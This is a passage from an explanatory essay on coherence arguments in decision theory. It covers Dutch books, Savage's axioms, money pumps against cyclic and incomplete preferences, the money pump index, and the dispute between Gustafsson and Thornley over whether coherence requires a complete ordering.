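The person with prices of 0.6 and 0.7 can also make a sure gain of 30 cents, if someone buys both tickets from her for $1.30. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and points out that it seems to support incoherence just as well as the Dutch book opposes it. His solution is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent agent will then also take a sure gain when offered one, so incoherence has no special advantage to offset its sure losses.

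### Which probabilities to have

Ramsey distinguished between whether someone's degrees of belief fit together and whether they are any good. He assigned the first question to a logic of consistency, which includes the laws of probability, and the second to a logic of truth, which concerns how well habits of forming beliefs match the facts. One of his examples is the habit of expecting yellow toadstools to be unwholesome. The best degree of belief for this habit to produce is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Someone who puts this at 10% when the true proportion is 90% can still be consistent, provided they are 90% confident that the toadstool is wholesome.

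De Finetti accepted that coherence leaves the choice of probabilities open, and he did not look for a further rule to settle it. In his view, the mathematics identifies the coherent opinions, and each person has to choose among them using good judgement.

People who start with different opinions can still come to agree. Suppose one person considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and another is as confident that it is roughly fair as if they had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, the first gives the next toss a 75% chance of heads, and the second about 53%. After 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, their figures are about 80% and 77%. But a third person who began certain that the coin was fair would still say 50% and be coherent.

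Objective Bayesians reply that rationality restricts degrees of belief more tightly than the laws of probability do. They add principles such as the Principal Principle, which requires an agent to match its degrees of belief to the objective chances when it knows them. This rules out being 90% confident that a coin will land heads when the chance is known to be 50%. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) also gives a Dutch book argument for this principle. The argument needs a premise about chance, because prices of 90 cents for heads and 10 cents for tails add up to $1 and so expose nobody to a sure loss. But given the known chances, buying the $1 heads ticket for 90 cents loses 40 cents on average.

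Another candidate is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. It can give a single answer, but that answer may depend on how we list the possibilities. The principle gives red a probability of one half if we list the possibilities for a ball as red and not red, but one third if we list them as red, blue and green. To get a definite answer, a defender has to say which list is right.

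The mathematics of expected utility is neutral between de Finetti and his opponents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that we can interpret the theory's probabilities as an agent's degrees of belief, as objective chances, or as the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants.

### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky thinks the real argument for weighting outcomes by probabilities is the complete class theorem, proved by the statistician Abraham Wald, though he admits he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. A small example can still show how the theorem works.

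Suppose that carrying an umbrella lowers a walker's utility by 1 unit and getting wet lowers it by 4. The forecast is right on 80% of rainy days and 80% of dry days. The walker must choose among four decision rules, each of which assigns an action to each forecast.

| Rule | Average cost if it rains | Average cost if it is dry | Best if the initial probability of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 1 | 1 | above about 57% |
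| Follow the forecast | 1.6 | 0.2 | about 8% to 57% |
| Never carry | 4 | 0 | below about 8% |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 3.4 | 0.8 | never best |

Doing the opposite of the forecast is worse than following it in both kinds of weather, so it is dominated. None of the other three rules is dominated, and each is best for someone with a suitable prior (the probabilities held before seeing the evidence). For example, a walker who starts with a 30% probability of rain should raise it to about 63% after a forecast of rain and lower it to about 10% after a dry one. Carrying an umbrella is worthwhile when the probability of rain is above 25%, so this walker follows the forecast.

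To see why this works in general, we can plot each rule as a point on a graph, with its loss in rain on one axis and its loss in dry weather on the other. Choosing between rules at random fills in the space between the points and produces a solid shape with no dents. The undominated rules lie on its lower-left edge, and at any point on that edge we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of rain and dry weather, which are the prior. Wald proved the result for a much wider range of problems, under some technical conditions.

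The theorem shows that an undominated rule fits some prior, but it doesn't determine which prior to use. Any prior that gives both rain and dry weather some probability leads to an undominated rule. If another rule had no greater loss in either kind of weather and a smaller loss in one, its average loss would be lower, so the first rule could not have been the best under that prior. The theorem also takes the losses as given. If getting wet were a loss of 40 units instead of 4, the same approach would favor taking an umbrella at much lower probabilities of rain.

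### Savage's axioms

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published a theory that derives probabilities and utilities together. Savage's agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Leaving the umbrella at home, for instance, assigns a miserable walk to rain and a comfortable one to dry weather. If the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, the agent ranks acts by expected utility, with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its scale and zero point.

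"Exactly one" means that each agent's preferences fix that agent's probabilities. Another agent's preferences may fix different ones, so a walker who thinks rain 70% likely and one who thinks it 5% likely can both satisfy the axioms. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* says that the axioms are compatible with quite arbitrary assignments of probability, although they require that the agent can divide events into ever less probable ones.

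In April 2026 a LessWrong post, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, raised a different problem. It presents a proof that any agent who satisfies Savage's axioms is indifferent between some act and another that dominates it, provided there are infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every set of states counts as an event. The proof extends to larger infinite sets of states with an extra assumption from set theory.

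The trouble arises because Savage's probabilities allow an event with positive probability to consist of infinitely many pieces that each have probability zero. Suppose we improve an act on every piece, by 1 unit of utility on the first, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on. The first thousand pieces together have probability zero, and the improvement on every later piece is less than 1/1,000, so the average gain is less than 1/1,000. The same reasoning works for any finite number of pieces, so the average gain must be zero. The improved act is better throughout an event that the agent thinks might happen, yet its expected utility is no higher.

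This is compatible with an older result. *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts Savage's proof that, given two of his other axioms, a third is equivalent to a dominance principle. But that principle, at least as *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* states it, covers only acts that divide the possibilities into finitely many events. The new result also does not produce a money pump, because the agent is indifferent between the two acts and does not prefer the worse one.

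One way to avoid the problem is to assume, as most probability theory does, that if separate events numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on each have probability zero, their combined probability is also zero. This blocks the construction. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists other ways, including an explicit dominance axiom and limits on which acts or states the theory covers. It concludes that anyone who relies on Savage's framework should say which extra principle rules out dominated acts. This matters for coherence arguments, which appeal largely because they promise that a coherent agent won't settle for a dominated option. But none of these repairs determines how likely rain is or how much a walker should mind getting wet.

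## Checking whether the loss is real

Whether the diner loses anything in the pizza trades depends on more than her three preferences about toppings. She has to want the penny but like pineapple enough to give up a penny for it. She has to answer each offer with whichever preference applies to it, without considering what the seller will offer next. Her preferences also have to stay the same throughout the trades. If any of these conditions fails, the seller may get nothing.

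Yudkowsky's footnotes in the Arbital essay suggest that a reader who doubts the penny matters can imagine a stronger preference, or count wasted time instead. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* takes the same approach in general terms. It defines a "souring" of an option as a version that is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise identical. For example, getting mushroom pizza and having a penny less is a souring of getting mushroom pizza. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y also prefers some souring of X to Y, even if only a very slight one. Without this assumption, a diner could escape every pump by never paying for anything.

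The assumption is plausible, but it doesn't follow from transitivity and completeness. An agent with the diner's circular preferences that cares only about which topping it gets, and not about money or time, could trade all day, end with the mushroom slice it started with, and lose nothing it wanted. The argument works against the diner because she also prefers more money to less, and the trades leave her with less. This is a small thing to assume about people, since nearly everyone has something they would rather not waste. But it is still a preference for a particular thing, so the money pump argument needs a premise that logic alone doesn't provide.

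### A diner who looks ahead

Now suppose the diner knows all the offers in advance, and the trading stops when she declines one. She can use backward induction, which means working out what she would do at the last offer and using that prediction to decide about the earlier ones.

- If she were holding onion and the seller offered mushroom, she would accept, because she prefers mushroom.
- If she were holding pineapple and the seller offered onion, accepting would therefore leave her with mushroom in the end. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she would decline.
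- At the start she is due to get mushroom, and the seller offers pineapple for a penny. She now knows that she would keep the pineapple, and it is worth a penny to her, so she pays.

The buyer has spent a penny and got a slice she prefers to the one she had. Her preferences are still cyclic, but the seller has not money-pumped her.

*Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) shows that the same defence works for cycles of any length, as long as a refusal ends the trading. An agent that makes the first trade has correctly predicted where the trading will end, so it must prefer that outcome to what it already has.

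Making a plan does not protect her unless she also predicts whether she will keep to it. Suppose she decides at the start to finish with onion. She buys the pineapple and swaps it for onion, as planned. Then the seller offers mushroom, which she prefers to onion. If nothing makes her keep to the plan, she accepts and ends up a penny poorer.

It is fair to tell the diner what offers are coming. A seller who knows more than the buyer can take advantage of sensible people, so we learn little about the diner's preferences from a pump that works only when she is uninformed. For this reason, many philosophers came to think that foresight defeated the money pump, and Rabinowicz had argued in 1995 that it stopped the standard version.

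### The upfront money pump

In 1997 Rabinowicz found a money pump that works on people who look ahead. The seller has three turns, and if the diner declines an offer, the seller repeats it on the next turn. The diner will accept whatever is offered on the last turn, since nothing follows it. Each acceptance moves her one step round the circle, from mushroom to pineapple to onion and back to mushroom. Accepting on an earlier turn therefore means finishing one step further round, and she prefers each step to the one before. She accepts all three offers and finishes with mushroom and a penny less, even though she foresaw this outcome.

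A weak point in this argument is that it requires the diner to trust her future choices even after she has made a mistake. Suppose instead she thinks that accepting the pineapple would be a mistake, followed by more mistakes that leave her stuck with pineapple. If she declines, she expects to choose sensibly and finish with onion. She prefers onion to pineapple, so she declines, and accepting would indeed have been a mistake.

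Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed the weak point by rearranging the offers. The diner again starts with mushroom. The seller tells her that there will be up to three offers, in this order, and that accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. Pay a penny and keep the mushroom.
2. Swap the mushroom for onion, free of charge.
3. Swap the mushroom for pineapple, free of charge.

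If she declines everything, she keeps both the mushroom and the penny. But she reasons backwards from the last offer. She would accept the pineapple if it were offered, because she prefers it to mushroom. So when the seller offers onion, she is choosing between onion and pineapple, and she would take the onion even though she likes it less than the mushroom she has. That makes the opening choice one between onion and mushroom less a penny. If her preference for mushroom over onion is worth a penny, she pays and ends up with the slice she already had.

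In this argument, accepting any offer ends the trading, so the diner never has to predict what she would do after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove the point by contradiction. If she could rationally decline to pay the penny, she would still trust herself when the onion came up. If she could rationally decline the onion too, she would expect to end with pineapple. But she prefers onion to pineapple, so declining the onion can't be rational. Declining to pay therefore leads to onion, which she likes less than mushroom minus a penny, so declining to pay can't be rational either, given her preferences.

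The loss can be large. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a longer series of offers in which the agent pays $1,000,000.02 at the outset to keep what it has. This requires about a hundred million offers and an agent whose preferences would all hold despite a one-cent difference in price, even when it is a million dollars down. Few people could meet that condition, but the loss of a single penny doesn't depend on it.

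The philosopher Tom Dougherty proposed a pump that avoids backward induction. The diner starts with one slice of each topping. The seller offers to replace her mushroom slice with pineapple for a penny, then a pineapple slice with onion, then an onion slice with mushroom, and makes all three offers whatever she answers. She prefers to make each swap regardless of what she does about the others, so looking ahead gives her no reason to decline. After accepting all three, she again has one slice of each but has lost a penny. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that the pump works only if her liking for an extra slice of onion doesn't depend on how many she already has, which is an odd assumption to make about food.

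### Keeping to a plan

A diner who can stick to a plan easily escapes the upfront pump. She decides to decline every offer, does so, and keeps her mushroom and her penny. McClennen calls this resolute choice, which also came up in the dispute over independence.

She first has to decide which outcome to aim for, which is awkward because her preferences are cyclic. She could finish with mushroom, onion, pineapple, or mushroom less a penny, and for each of these she prefers another. Rabinowicz calls a cycle vicious if it leaves the agent with no outcome worth choosing from the whole set, and benign otherwise. McClennen assumed that some outcome is always worth choosing.

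One rule that would make the diner's cycle harmless is to exclude an option if she prefers some other option both to it and to everything it beats. "Mushroom less a penny" beats only onion. Plain mushroom beats both onion and mushroom less a penny, so the rule excludes mushroom less a penny, but it excludes none of the three plain toppings. The diner can therefore keep her cycle and still identify the outcome to avoid, but she can't use the rule to decide which topping to prefer.

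Carrying out the plan is harder. When the seller offers pineapple, she must refuse it even though she prefers it to mushroom. She made the plan to avoid paying a penny for nothing, but by then the offer to take her penny has lapsed, and accepting the pineapple would cost her nothing. Gustafsson concludes that refusing it would be irrational, because her preferences at that moment already include everything she cares about.

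According to Rabinowicz, McClennen answers that adopting a plan changes how the agent evaluates later choices. Once committed to keeping the mushroom, she comes to prefer it to pineapple. This saves her the penny, but Gustafsson points out that it also concedes the argument. If she has to change her preferences to avoid the loss, something seems wrong with the ones she had. She might instead keep her preferences about toppings and add a preference for sticking to plans. But then "pineapple" and "pineapple after breaking my plan" become different options, and whether she may distinguish them is a question about how to describe options.

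Rabinowicz draws a more modest conclusion. People differ in self-control, and having more is useful, but an agent can be rational in each decision without being able to bind its later ones. On this view, rationality doesn't require resoluteness, and someone who can be exploited over a series of choices isn't thereby shown to be irrational. Suppose a couple own one mushroom slice between them. The wife prefers pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, and the husband prefers onion to pineapple. A seller sells the wife pineapple in exchange for the mushroom slice and a penny, swaps the pineapple for onion with the husband, and swaps the onion for mushroom with the wife. The couple have their original slice back and have lost a penny, although neither of them has cyclic preferences.

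The couple's case shows that a loss across several decisions need not come from a fault in anyone's preferences. But the couple obviously lose because they disagree, whereas the diner is one person who has the same three preferences at every offer and expects to keep them. Rabinowicz acknowledges this difference. If her preferences are not at fault, she must lose because she can't control her later choices, and the seller can exploit that only because her preferences are cyclic.

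### Does the diner have a reason to change?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, has raised a different problem. The diner may not have reason to see the lost penny as a waste, even though an outsider with orderly preferences would. Losing a penny is bad by one of her preferences, but it is also the result of a series of pizza trades that she saw as improvements. Grace asks why she should change her preferences because of the one comparison and ignore the others.

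We can write this out using the diner's own preferences, with ">" for "is preferred to":

mushroom > mushroom less a penny
mushroom less a penny > onion less a penny > pineapple less a penny > mushroom

By the top line, she has lost something. The bottom line leads from the mushroom slice she started with up to the one she ended with, so by that line she seems to have gained. Together, the two lines form a cycle of four options. The preference for keeping the penny is one link in that cycle, and the shape of a cycle gives no reason to trust any one link over the others.

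Grace's own example is a creature that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will sell two apples for $1 each and then buy one back for $2. If it does this twice, it goes from four apples to two without minding any of the trades. By following its indifferences far enough, it can get from anything to anything, so Grace suggests that it implicitly values everything equally. From that position, it could equally call becoming more coherent or less coherent an improvement.

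The best reply is that the two lines don't have equal standing. The diner actually prefers mushroom to mushroom less a penny. She has no preference the other way, only a chain of three preferences that would imply one if her preferences were transitive, and they aren't. By using the word "implicitly", Grace treats the chain as a preference anyway. If we use only the comparisons the diner makes, we can apply the rule that a resolute diner used to choose a plan. Plain mushroom beats the soured slice and everything the soured slice beats, so she can recognise the soured slice as a bad result without first repairing her preferences. She does have to accept the rule, and it gives her only a reason to avoid the loss. That is weaker than a reason to reform her preferences, since she might avoid the loss by walking past the pizza stall.

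Another reply is that each of the six orderings without ties would, if she adopted it and still liked money, lead her to regard the round trip as a waste of a penny. So she can know that she will regret the penny without knowing how she will settle her preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes a similar case, a company that cycles through three chief executives with different views of everything. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it tries to cut whatever is not central to the business. The three may never agree on a strategy, but each of them could agree that the company wastes effort by starting and abandoning policies. Grace can answer that this judges the diner by preferences the diner doesn't yet have. That is true, but it is hard to think of preferences the diner might plausibly adopt that would make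 the penny well spent.

A third kind of reply doesn't appeal to her reasons. *Agency and Coherence* argues that incoherent agents run into traps in nature only at random, but that coherent agents will seek out incoherent ones and exploit them. If so, incoherent agents will tend to lose resources whatever they think about it. This may explain why they become rarer or more coherent, but it doesn't show that any of them has a reason to change. Grace accepts that something pushes agents towards coherence, and defends a version of that view for AI in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021).

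### A warning or a symptom

These replies treat the money pump in two different ways. One is to read it pragmatically, as a warning that a diner with circular preferences will lose money. How much the warning matters depends on how many sellers would exploit her, how much they would take, and how hard it would be for her to sort out her preferences. In a town with no such sellers, she could sensibly keep her circular preferences.

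Gustafsson rejects this reading and says the argument isn't meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful. On his view, the lost penny is a symptom of a conflict that was in the diner's preferences before any seller arrived. He holds that if preferences would force an agent to do something irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which sellers they happen to meet.

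If the loss is read as a symptom, the argument no longer depends on luck, but it does depend on the premise that the conflict is a defect, and Rabinowicz doubts that exploitability alone can establish this. Preferences can have good grounds even if they have bad consequences. Rabinowicz uses an example from George Schumm, in which a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. Some shades are too close for her to tell apart, so between any two boxes she can see a difference in only one color. She prefers the second box to the first for its blue ball, the third to the second for its green ball, and the first to the third for its red ball. Her preferences form a cycle, yet each rests on the only difference she can see.

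A seller could pump her, but telling her so doesn't show which comparison she got wrong. Someone who thinks all three comparisons are reasonable will see the pump as an unlucky side effect of having good reasons, while someone who thinks they can't all be right will see it as confirmation. The penny makes the conflict vivid, but I would not expect it to change the mind of someone who already understands the conflict and sees nothing wrong with it.

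### How much money?

Economists have measured the size of the symptom. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) introduced the money pump index, the share of a consumer's spending that a trader could extract by exploiting contradictions in what the consumer buys. They call this trader a fictional character, and the index can be positive even if nobody exploits the consumer.

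The index treats a shopper's purchases as evidence of her preferences. If she buys one basket of food when she could have afforded another, her choice shows that she ranks the one she bought at least as high as the other, and strictly higher if the other was cheaper. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example with three shopping trips. The table shows the cost of each basket at each trip's prices, with her actual purchases in bold.

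| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices on trip 1 | **11** | 8 | 15 |
| Prices on trip 2 | 7 | **9** | 8 |
| Prices on trip 3 | 12 | 13 | **15** |

On trip 1 she paid 11 for basket 1 when basket 2 cost 8, and on trip 2 she paid 9 for basket 2 when basket 1 cost 7, so her choices rank each basket above the other. A trader could buy basket 2 at the first trip's prices and basket 1 at the second trip's prices for 8 + 7 = 15, then sell her both for 11 + 9 = 20. The profit is 5 out of 20, so the index for this cycle is 25%. For the cycle between baskets 2 and 3, the profit is 3 out of 24, or 12.5%, and for the cycle through all three baskets it is 7 out of 35, or 20%. The average across the three cycles is about 19%.

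Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the food purchases of 494 American households over two years in the early 1990s. They found contradictions, mostly small, in 396 of the households. The index was typically about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month for a household spending the average of $213. It was higher among households that were poorer, older, less educated or smaller. They could not rule out that the households were perfectly consistent and the contradictions came from errors in the recorded prices.

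Averaging over every cycle is impractical. Each household had 26 observations, which allow about 4 × 10^25 cycles, so in 2011 Echenique and colleagues looked only at cycles of up to four purchases. Other researchers proved in 2013 that computing the exact average is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases. Kader refines the estimate by putting a household's purchases in a random order, extracting a small set of cycles from which all the others can be built, and repeating this with new random orders. Short cycles turn up too often in these sets, so Kader gives them less weight. The resulting estimate approaches the exact average as the number of random orders grows. For the same 396 households it gives a mean of 6.07%, against 6.10% from the short cycles alone, so leaving out the longer cycles had little effect on the mean.

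The size of an incoherence also depends on how it is measured. An older index, proposed by Sydney Afriat in 1967, measures how much wasted spending we would have to tolerate before the contradictions disappeared. Breaking each cycle at its weakest link is enough to remove them, whereas the money pump index adds up all the links. Echenique and colleagues construct purchases that are almost perfectly consistent by Afriat's measure while the money pump index approaches 100%. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) defines a "total money pump" as the most a trader could extract with the best strategy. This can be positive even for a shopper whose purchases fit an ordinary utility function, because it tests for something stricter, such as valuing an extra dollar equally on every trip, so the result again depends on an assumption about how the agent values money.

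We can't tell from any of these numbers which basket the shopper ought to prefer. The 25% in Kader's example comes from adding her overspending on trip 1 to her overspending on trip 2, and the total would be the same whichever basket was the mistake. If we swapped the names of two foods throughout the data, along with their prices and quantities, every figure in the table would stay the same. A household that spends its entire food budget on bacon every month has an index of zero, and so does one that spends it all on cereal.

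## Whether coherence requires a complete ordering

Every seller so far has profited either from a cycle in the buyer's preferences or from an indifference that a penny could turn into a preference. A diner who has no view about how pineapple compares with mushroom has neither, so an argument for a complete ordering needs a different money pump.

### Gaps and ties

Suppose a diner prefers neither a slice of pineapple pizza to a slice of mushroom pizza nor the reverse. She may consider the two equally good, which is a tie, or she may have no ranking of them, which is a preferential gap. The small-improvement test distinguishes these cases by adding a penny to the pineapple slice. If the slices were tied, she should now prefer the pineapple with the penny to the mushroom, because any improvement to one side breaks a tie. If she still has no preference, she has a gap.

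The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives an example with higher stakes. Someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and can't rank them. Adding a dollar to the egg is unlikely to help them rank the two.

The diner has to choose something, but she could toss a coin whether she has a tie or a gap, so we can learn very little from a single choice and more from a series of them. Suppose she picks pineapple over mushroom, and later swaps the pineapple for mushroom when the seller offers this for free. If her preferences haven't changed, she prefers neither. The seller then offers her pineapple plus a penny in exchange for the mushroom, and she refuses. A diner with a tie who likes money would have accepted, so this diner has a gap.

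The test relies on transitivity. A diner could be indifferent between mushroom and pineapple, and between mushroom and pineapple plus a penny, yet prefer pineapple plus a penny to plain pineapple. Her preferences are complete but not transitive, and she gives the same answers as a diner with a gap. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness, and conclude that the tests need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice. Unlike the diner with a cycle, the diner with a gap can still pick a slice to which she prefers nothing else on offer.

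If we allow gaps but not ties, a diner can have 19 transitive patterns of preference over three toppings. Only six of them are the full orderings counted earlier.

| Pattern | Number |
|---|---|
| All three toppings ranked | 6 |
| One topping above two others, with a gap between those two | 3 |
| Two toppings above the third, with a gap between those two | 3 |
| No preferences at all | 1 |
| One topping above another, with gaps between the third and both | 6 |

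In the middle three rows, we could treat the gaps as ties and find a utility function that fits. This doesn't work for the bottom row. If onion is above pineapple and mushroom is unranked against both, mushroom would need the same utility as both, but onion's utility has to be higher than pineapple's. The small-improvement test produces this pattern, with pineapple plus a penny above pineapple and mushroom unranked against both.

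A set of utility functions can represent such a diner, though a single one can't. Some functions in the set put mushroom above both pineapple options, others put it below both, and she prefers one option to another only when all of them agree. Nau proves in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) that, for gambles, removing completeness from a standard list of axioms replaces the single expected utility function with a set of them.

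### A pump that the diner can decline

The philosopher Ruth Chang described a money pump for preferential gaps in 1997. A diner has a pineapple slice, and a seller offers to swap it for mushroom for free. If she accepts, the seller offers to swap the mushroom for pineapple for a penny. She has no preference between mushroom and pineapple, even when the pineapple costs a penny, so neither swap goes against her preferences. If she makes both, she has a pineapple slice again and is a penny poorer.

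She may do this, but she doesn't have to. A diner with a cycle who refuses a swap turns down something she prefers, whereas this diner can refuse either swap without acting against any preference. The seller also can't rely on her to make both swaps, because she might accept the mushroom and keep it, and then the seller has only exchanged one slice for another. So the pump shows only that a gap makes a loss possible.

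### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson accepts that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, but uses it as a step towards a pump that the diner can't decline.

If she makes both swaps, she has paid for a slice she could have kept for free. Gustafsson holds that this is irrational, and that a series of decisions can be irrational only if one of the decisions is, or the preferences behind them are. The later swap seems rational, because by then she has given up her original slice and is choosing between two options she can't rank. So if her preferences are rational, her mistake was to give up the pineapple. Whether a decision is rational can't depend on what the agent happens to do afterwards, so giving it up was a mistake even if she goes on to keep the mushroom. Gustafsson concludes that a diner with gaps in her preferences must not give up a slice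 when that leads to a choice between a soured version of it and something she doesn't prefer to that soured version.

Caution protects her from Chang's pump but exposes her to a new one. She again has pineapple, she knows all the offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. Pay a penny and keep the pineapple.
2. Pay two pennies and keep the pineapple.
3. Swap the pineapple for mushroom, free of charge.
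4. Swap the pineapple for mushroom and pay a penny as well.

If she declines every offer, she keeps her slice and her money. But she can't rank pineapple against mushroom less a penny, so she might accept the last offer. If she declines the free mushroom, she could therefore end up with mushroom less a penny, so, being cautious, she takes it. The two-penny offer then becomes a choice between pineapple less two pennies and mushroom. She can't rank those either, so she might pay the two pennies. To avoid that risk, she pays one penny at the opening offer.

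The layout resembles the upfront pump, but her preferences contain no cycle. The argument does require her gap to remain when either option is made slightly worse. Gustafsson defends this requirement on the grounds that a gap reflects some perplexity about how the options compare, and if that perplexity remains when one option is made slightly worse, it should also remain when the other is made slightly worse instead.

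The stakes are high, because Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Take the earlier diner who prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom but is indifferent between onion and mushroom. A penny breaks his tie, so if his preference for onion over pineapple is worth a penny, he has a cycle:

mushroom > onion less a penny > pineapple > mushroom

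If he had a preferential gap between onion and mushroom instead, the penny wouldn't create a preference and there would be no cycle to exploit. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity therefore depends on completeness, though his argument against cycles does not.

### Thornley's reply

In 2023 Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems which state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Writers on AI had claimed for years that such theorems exist, so he checked the ones they cited.

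None of the theorems usually cited as coherence theorems shows that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive expected utility from axioms that include completeness, and they don't refer to dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they restrict degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences over outcomes. Omohundro set out to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities alone, but Thornley found that the derivation included no argument for completeness.

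Money-pump arguments depend on premises that someone could reject, so they are not theorems about rationality. Thornley rejects the premise that only the options still available should affect a decision. He proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences should never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down.

In Chang's pump, a diner who follows this rule can swap her pineapple for mushroom. She then refuses pineapple less a penny, because she has already turned down pineapple, and keeps the mushroom. The rule also removes the reason for caution in the longer pump. Once she has declined to pay one penny, she won't pay two. If she declines the free mushroom, she won't later accept mushroom less a penny. So she can decline the opening offer, knowing that she will finish with all her money and either pineapple or mushroom.

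Thornley also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Suppose the diner has turned down pineapple and must now choose between two other slices. The rule could conflict with her preferences only by excluding the slice she likes better. It excludes that slice only if she likes it less than pineapple, and then, by transitivity, she likes the other slice less than pineapple too. But then she could have foreseen that turning down pineapple would leave her with something worse, and she would not have turned it down.

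### Should the past matter?

Gustafsson objects that the rule makes her decision depend on a sunk cost. When she has mushroom and the seller offers pineapple less a penny, plain pineapple is no longer available, and nothing about the two remaining options favours mushroom. If she had begun with mushroom and received the same offer, the rule would have let her accept. Gustafsson classes the rule as a conservative form of resolute choice. He also notes that she could avoid the loss equally well by completing her preferences, so the threat of a loss isn't enough by itself to justify the rule.

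Thornley replies that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while Thornley is asking what a very capable machine would do. Thornley is willing to grant that the agent has no reason to refuse the soured slice at the later choice. But a very capable machine might be disposed to refuse it anyway, and that possibility is enough to block the prediction that capable machines will have complete preferences.

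This answers the prediction but not Gustafsson's claim about rationality. On that claim, the diner with a gap is in a stronger position than the resolute diner with a cycle, who has to refuse pineapple while preferring it to what she has. The diner with a gap refuses something she doesn't prefer, so she needs no willpower, only a memory and a way of breaking deadlocks. If she can rationally settle a deadlock by tossing a coin, it is hard to see why she couldn't rationally settle it by remembering what she gave up. Gustafsson can still say that she isn't required to settle it that way, and that the danger remains unless she is. How serious this is depends on whether a permissible mistake that she can always avoid counts against her preferences or only against careless choosing.

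### The quarrel over the word "theorem"

Other critics thought Thornley's argument succeeded only because of how he defined his terms. They said that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is plainly about coherence, and that denying this is like denying that Arrow's impossibility theorem is about voting because it makes assumptions about what a good voting system is like. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah offered a small theorem as a counterexample. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for every switch between two states of the world, and no loop of switches earns the seller a profit. If the agent would pay to switch from mushroom to pineapple, and from pineapple to onion, then it must demand payment to switch from onion back to mushroom.

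Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out cycles without establishing expected utility. It also assumes completeness, as Shah had noted, since an agent with a price for every switch can compare every pair of options.

By the end, Shah and Thornley agreed about the mathematics. The complete class theorem shows that if an agent has complete and transitive preferences, it must maximise expected utility or risk a dominated strategy. Shah thought that a plain-English summary could reasonably leave out the condition about preferences. But that condition matters when asking whether coherence requires a complete ordering, because it assumes that the agent already has one.

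### Planning for a coin toss

Thornley's rule isn't enough on its own when chance is involved. Suppose a coin toss decides which choice the diner gets. On heads, she can have pineapple, or she can have mushroom and lose a penny. On tails, she can have mushroom, or she can have pineapple and lose a penny. She can't rank the two options in either case, and she hasn't turned anything down before the toss, so the rule allows her to take either one. But if she would take the option that loses a penny in both cases, she has an even chance of pineapple or mushroom and is certain to lose a penny. If she would take the other option in both cases, she has the same even chance and keeps the penny.

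Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, deals with such cases by having the agent choose between whole plans, each of which covers both heads and tails. At every stage, the agent may pick any plan that is still acceptable to it, unless that plan was strictly worse at an earlier stage than another plan that is still acceptable. Of the diner's four plans for the coin toss, this rule excludes only the one that takes the soured slice on both heads and tails.

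Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss, passes up a sure gain, or has to choose against its preferences. The proof covers uncertain outcomes as well as certain ones. It requires only that the preferences contain no loop in which each option is at least as good as the next and one is strictly better. Economists call this condition Suzumura consistency, and it is weaker than transitivity. Such preferences may have gaps, but one can always fill them to make a complete and transitive ordering.

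### Acting as if the ordering were complete

If the diner takes mushroom and then refuses pineapple minus a penny, an observer might conclude that she prefers mushroom. Several of Thornley's readers suspected that the rule completes an agent's preferences one decision at a time. Thornley agreed that something like this can happen once an agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, though this may take a very long time.

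Suppose the seller lets the diner swap between pineapple and mushroom as often as she likes. After turning down each of them once, she will never again accept either slice less a penny. But she can still choose either plain pineapple or plain mushroom, however many more swaps she makes.

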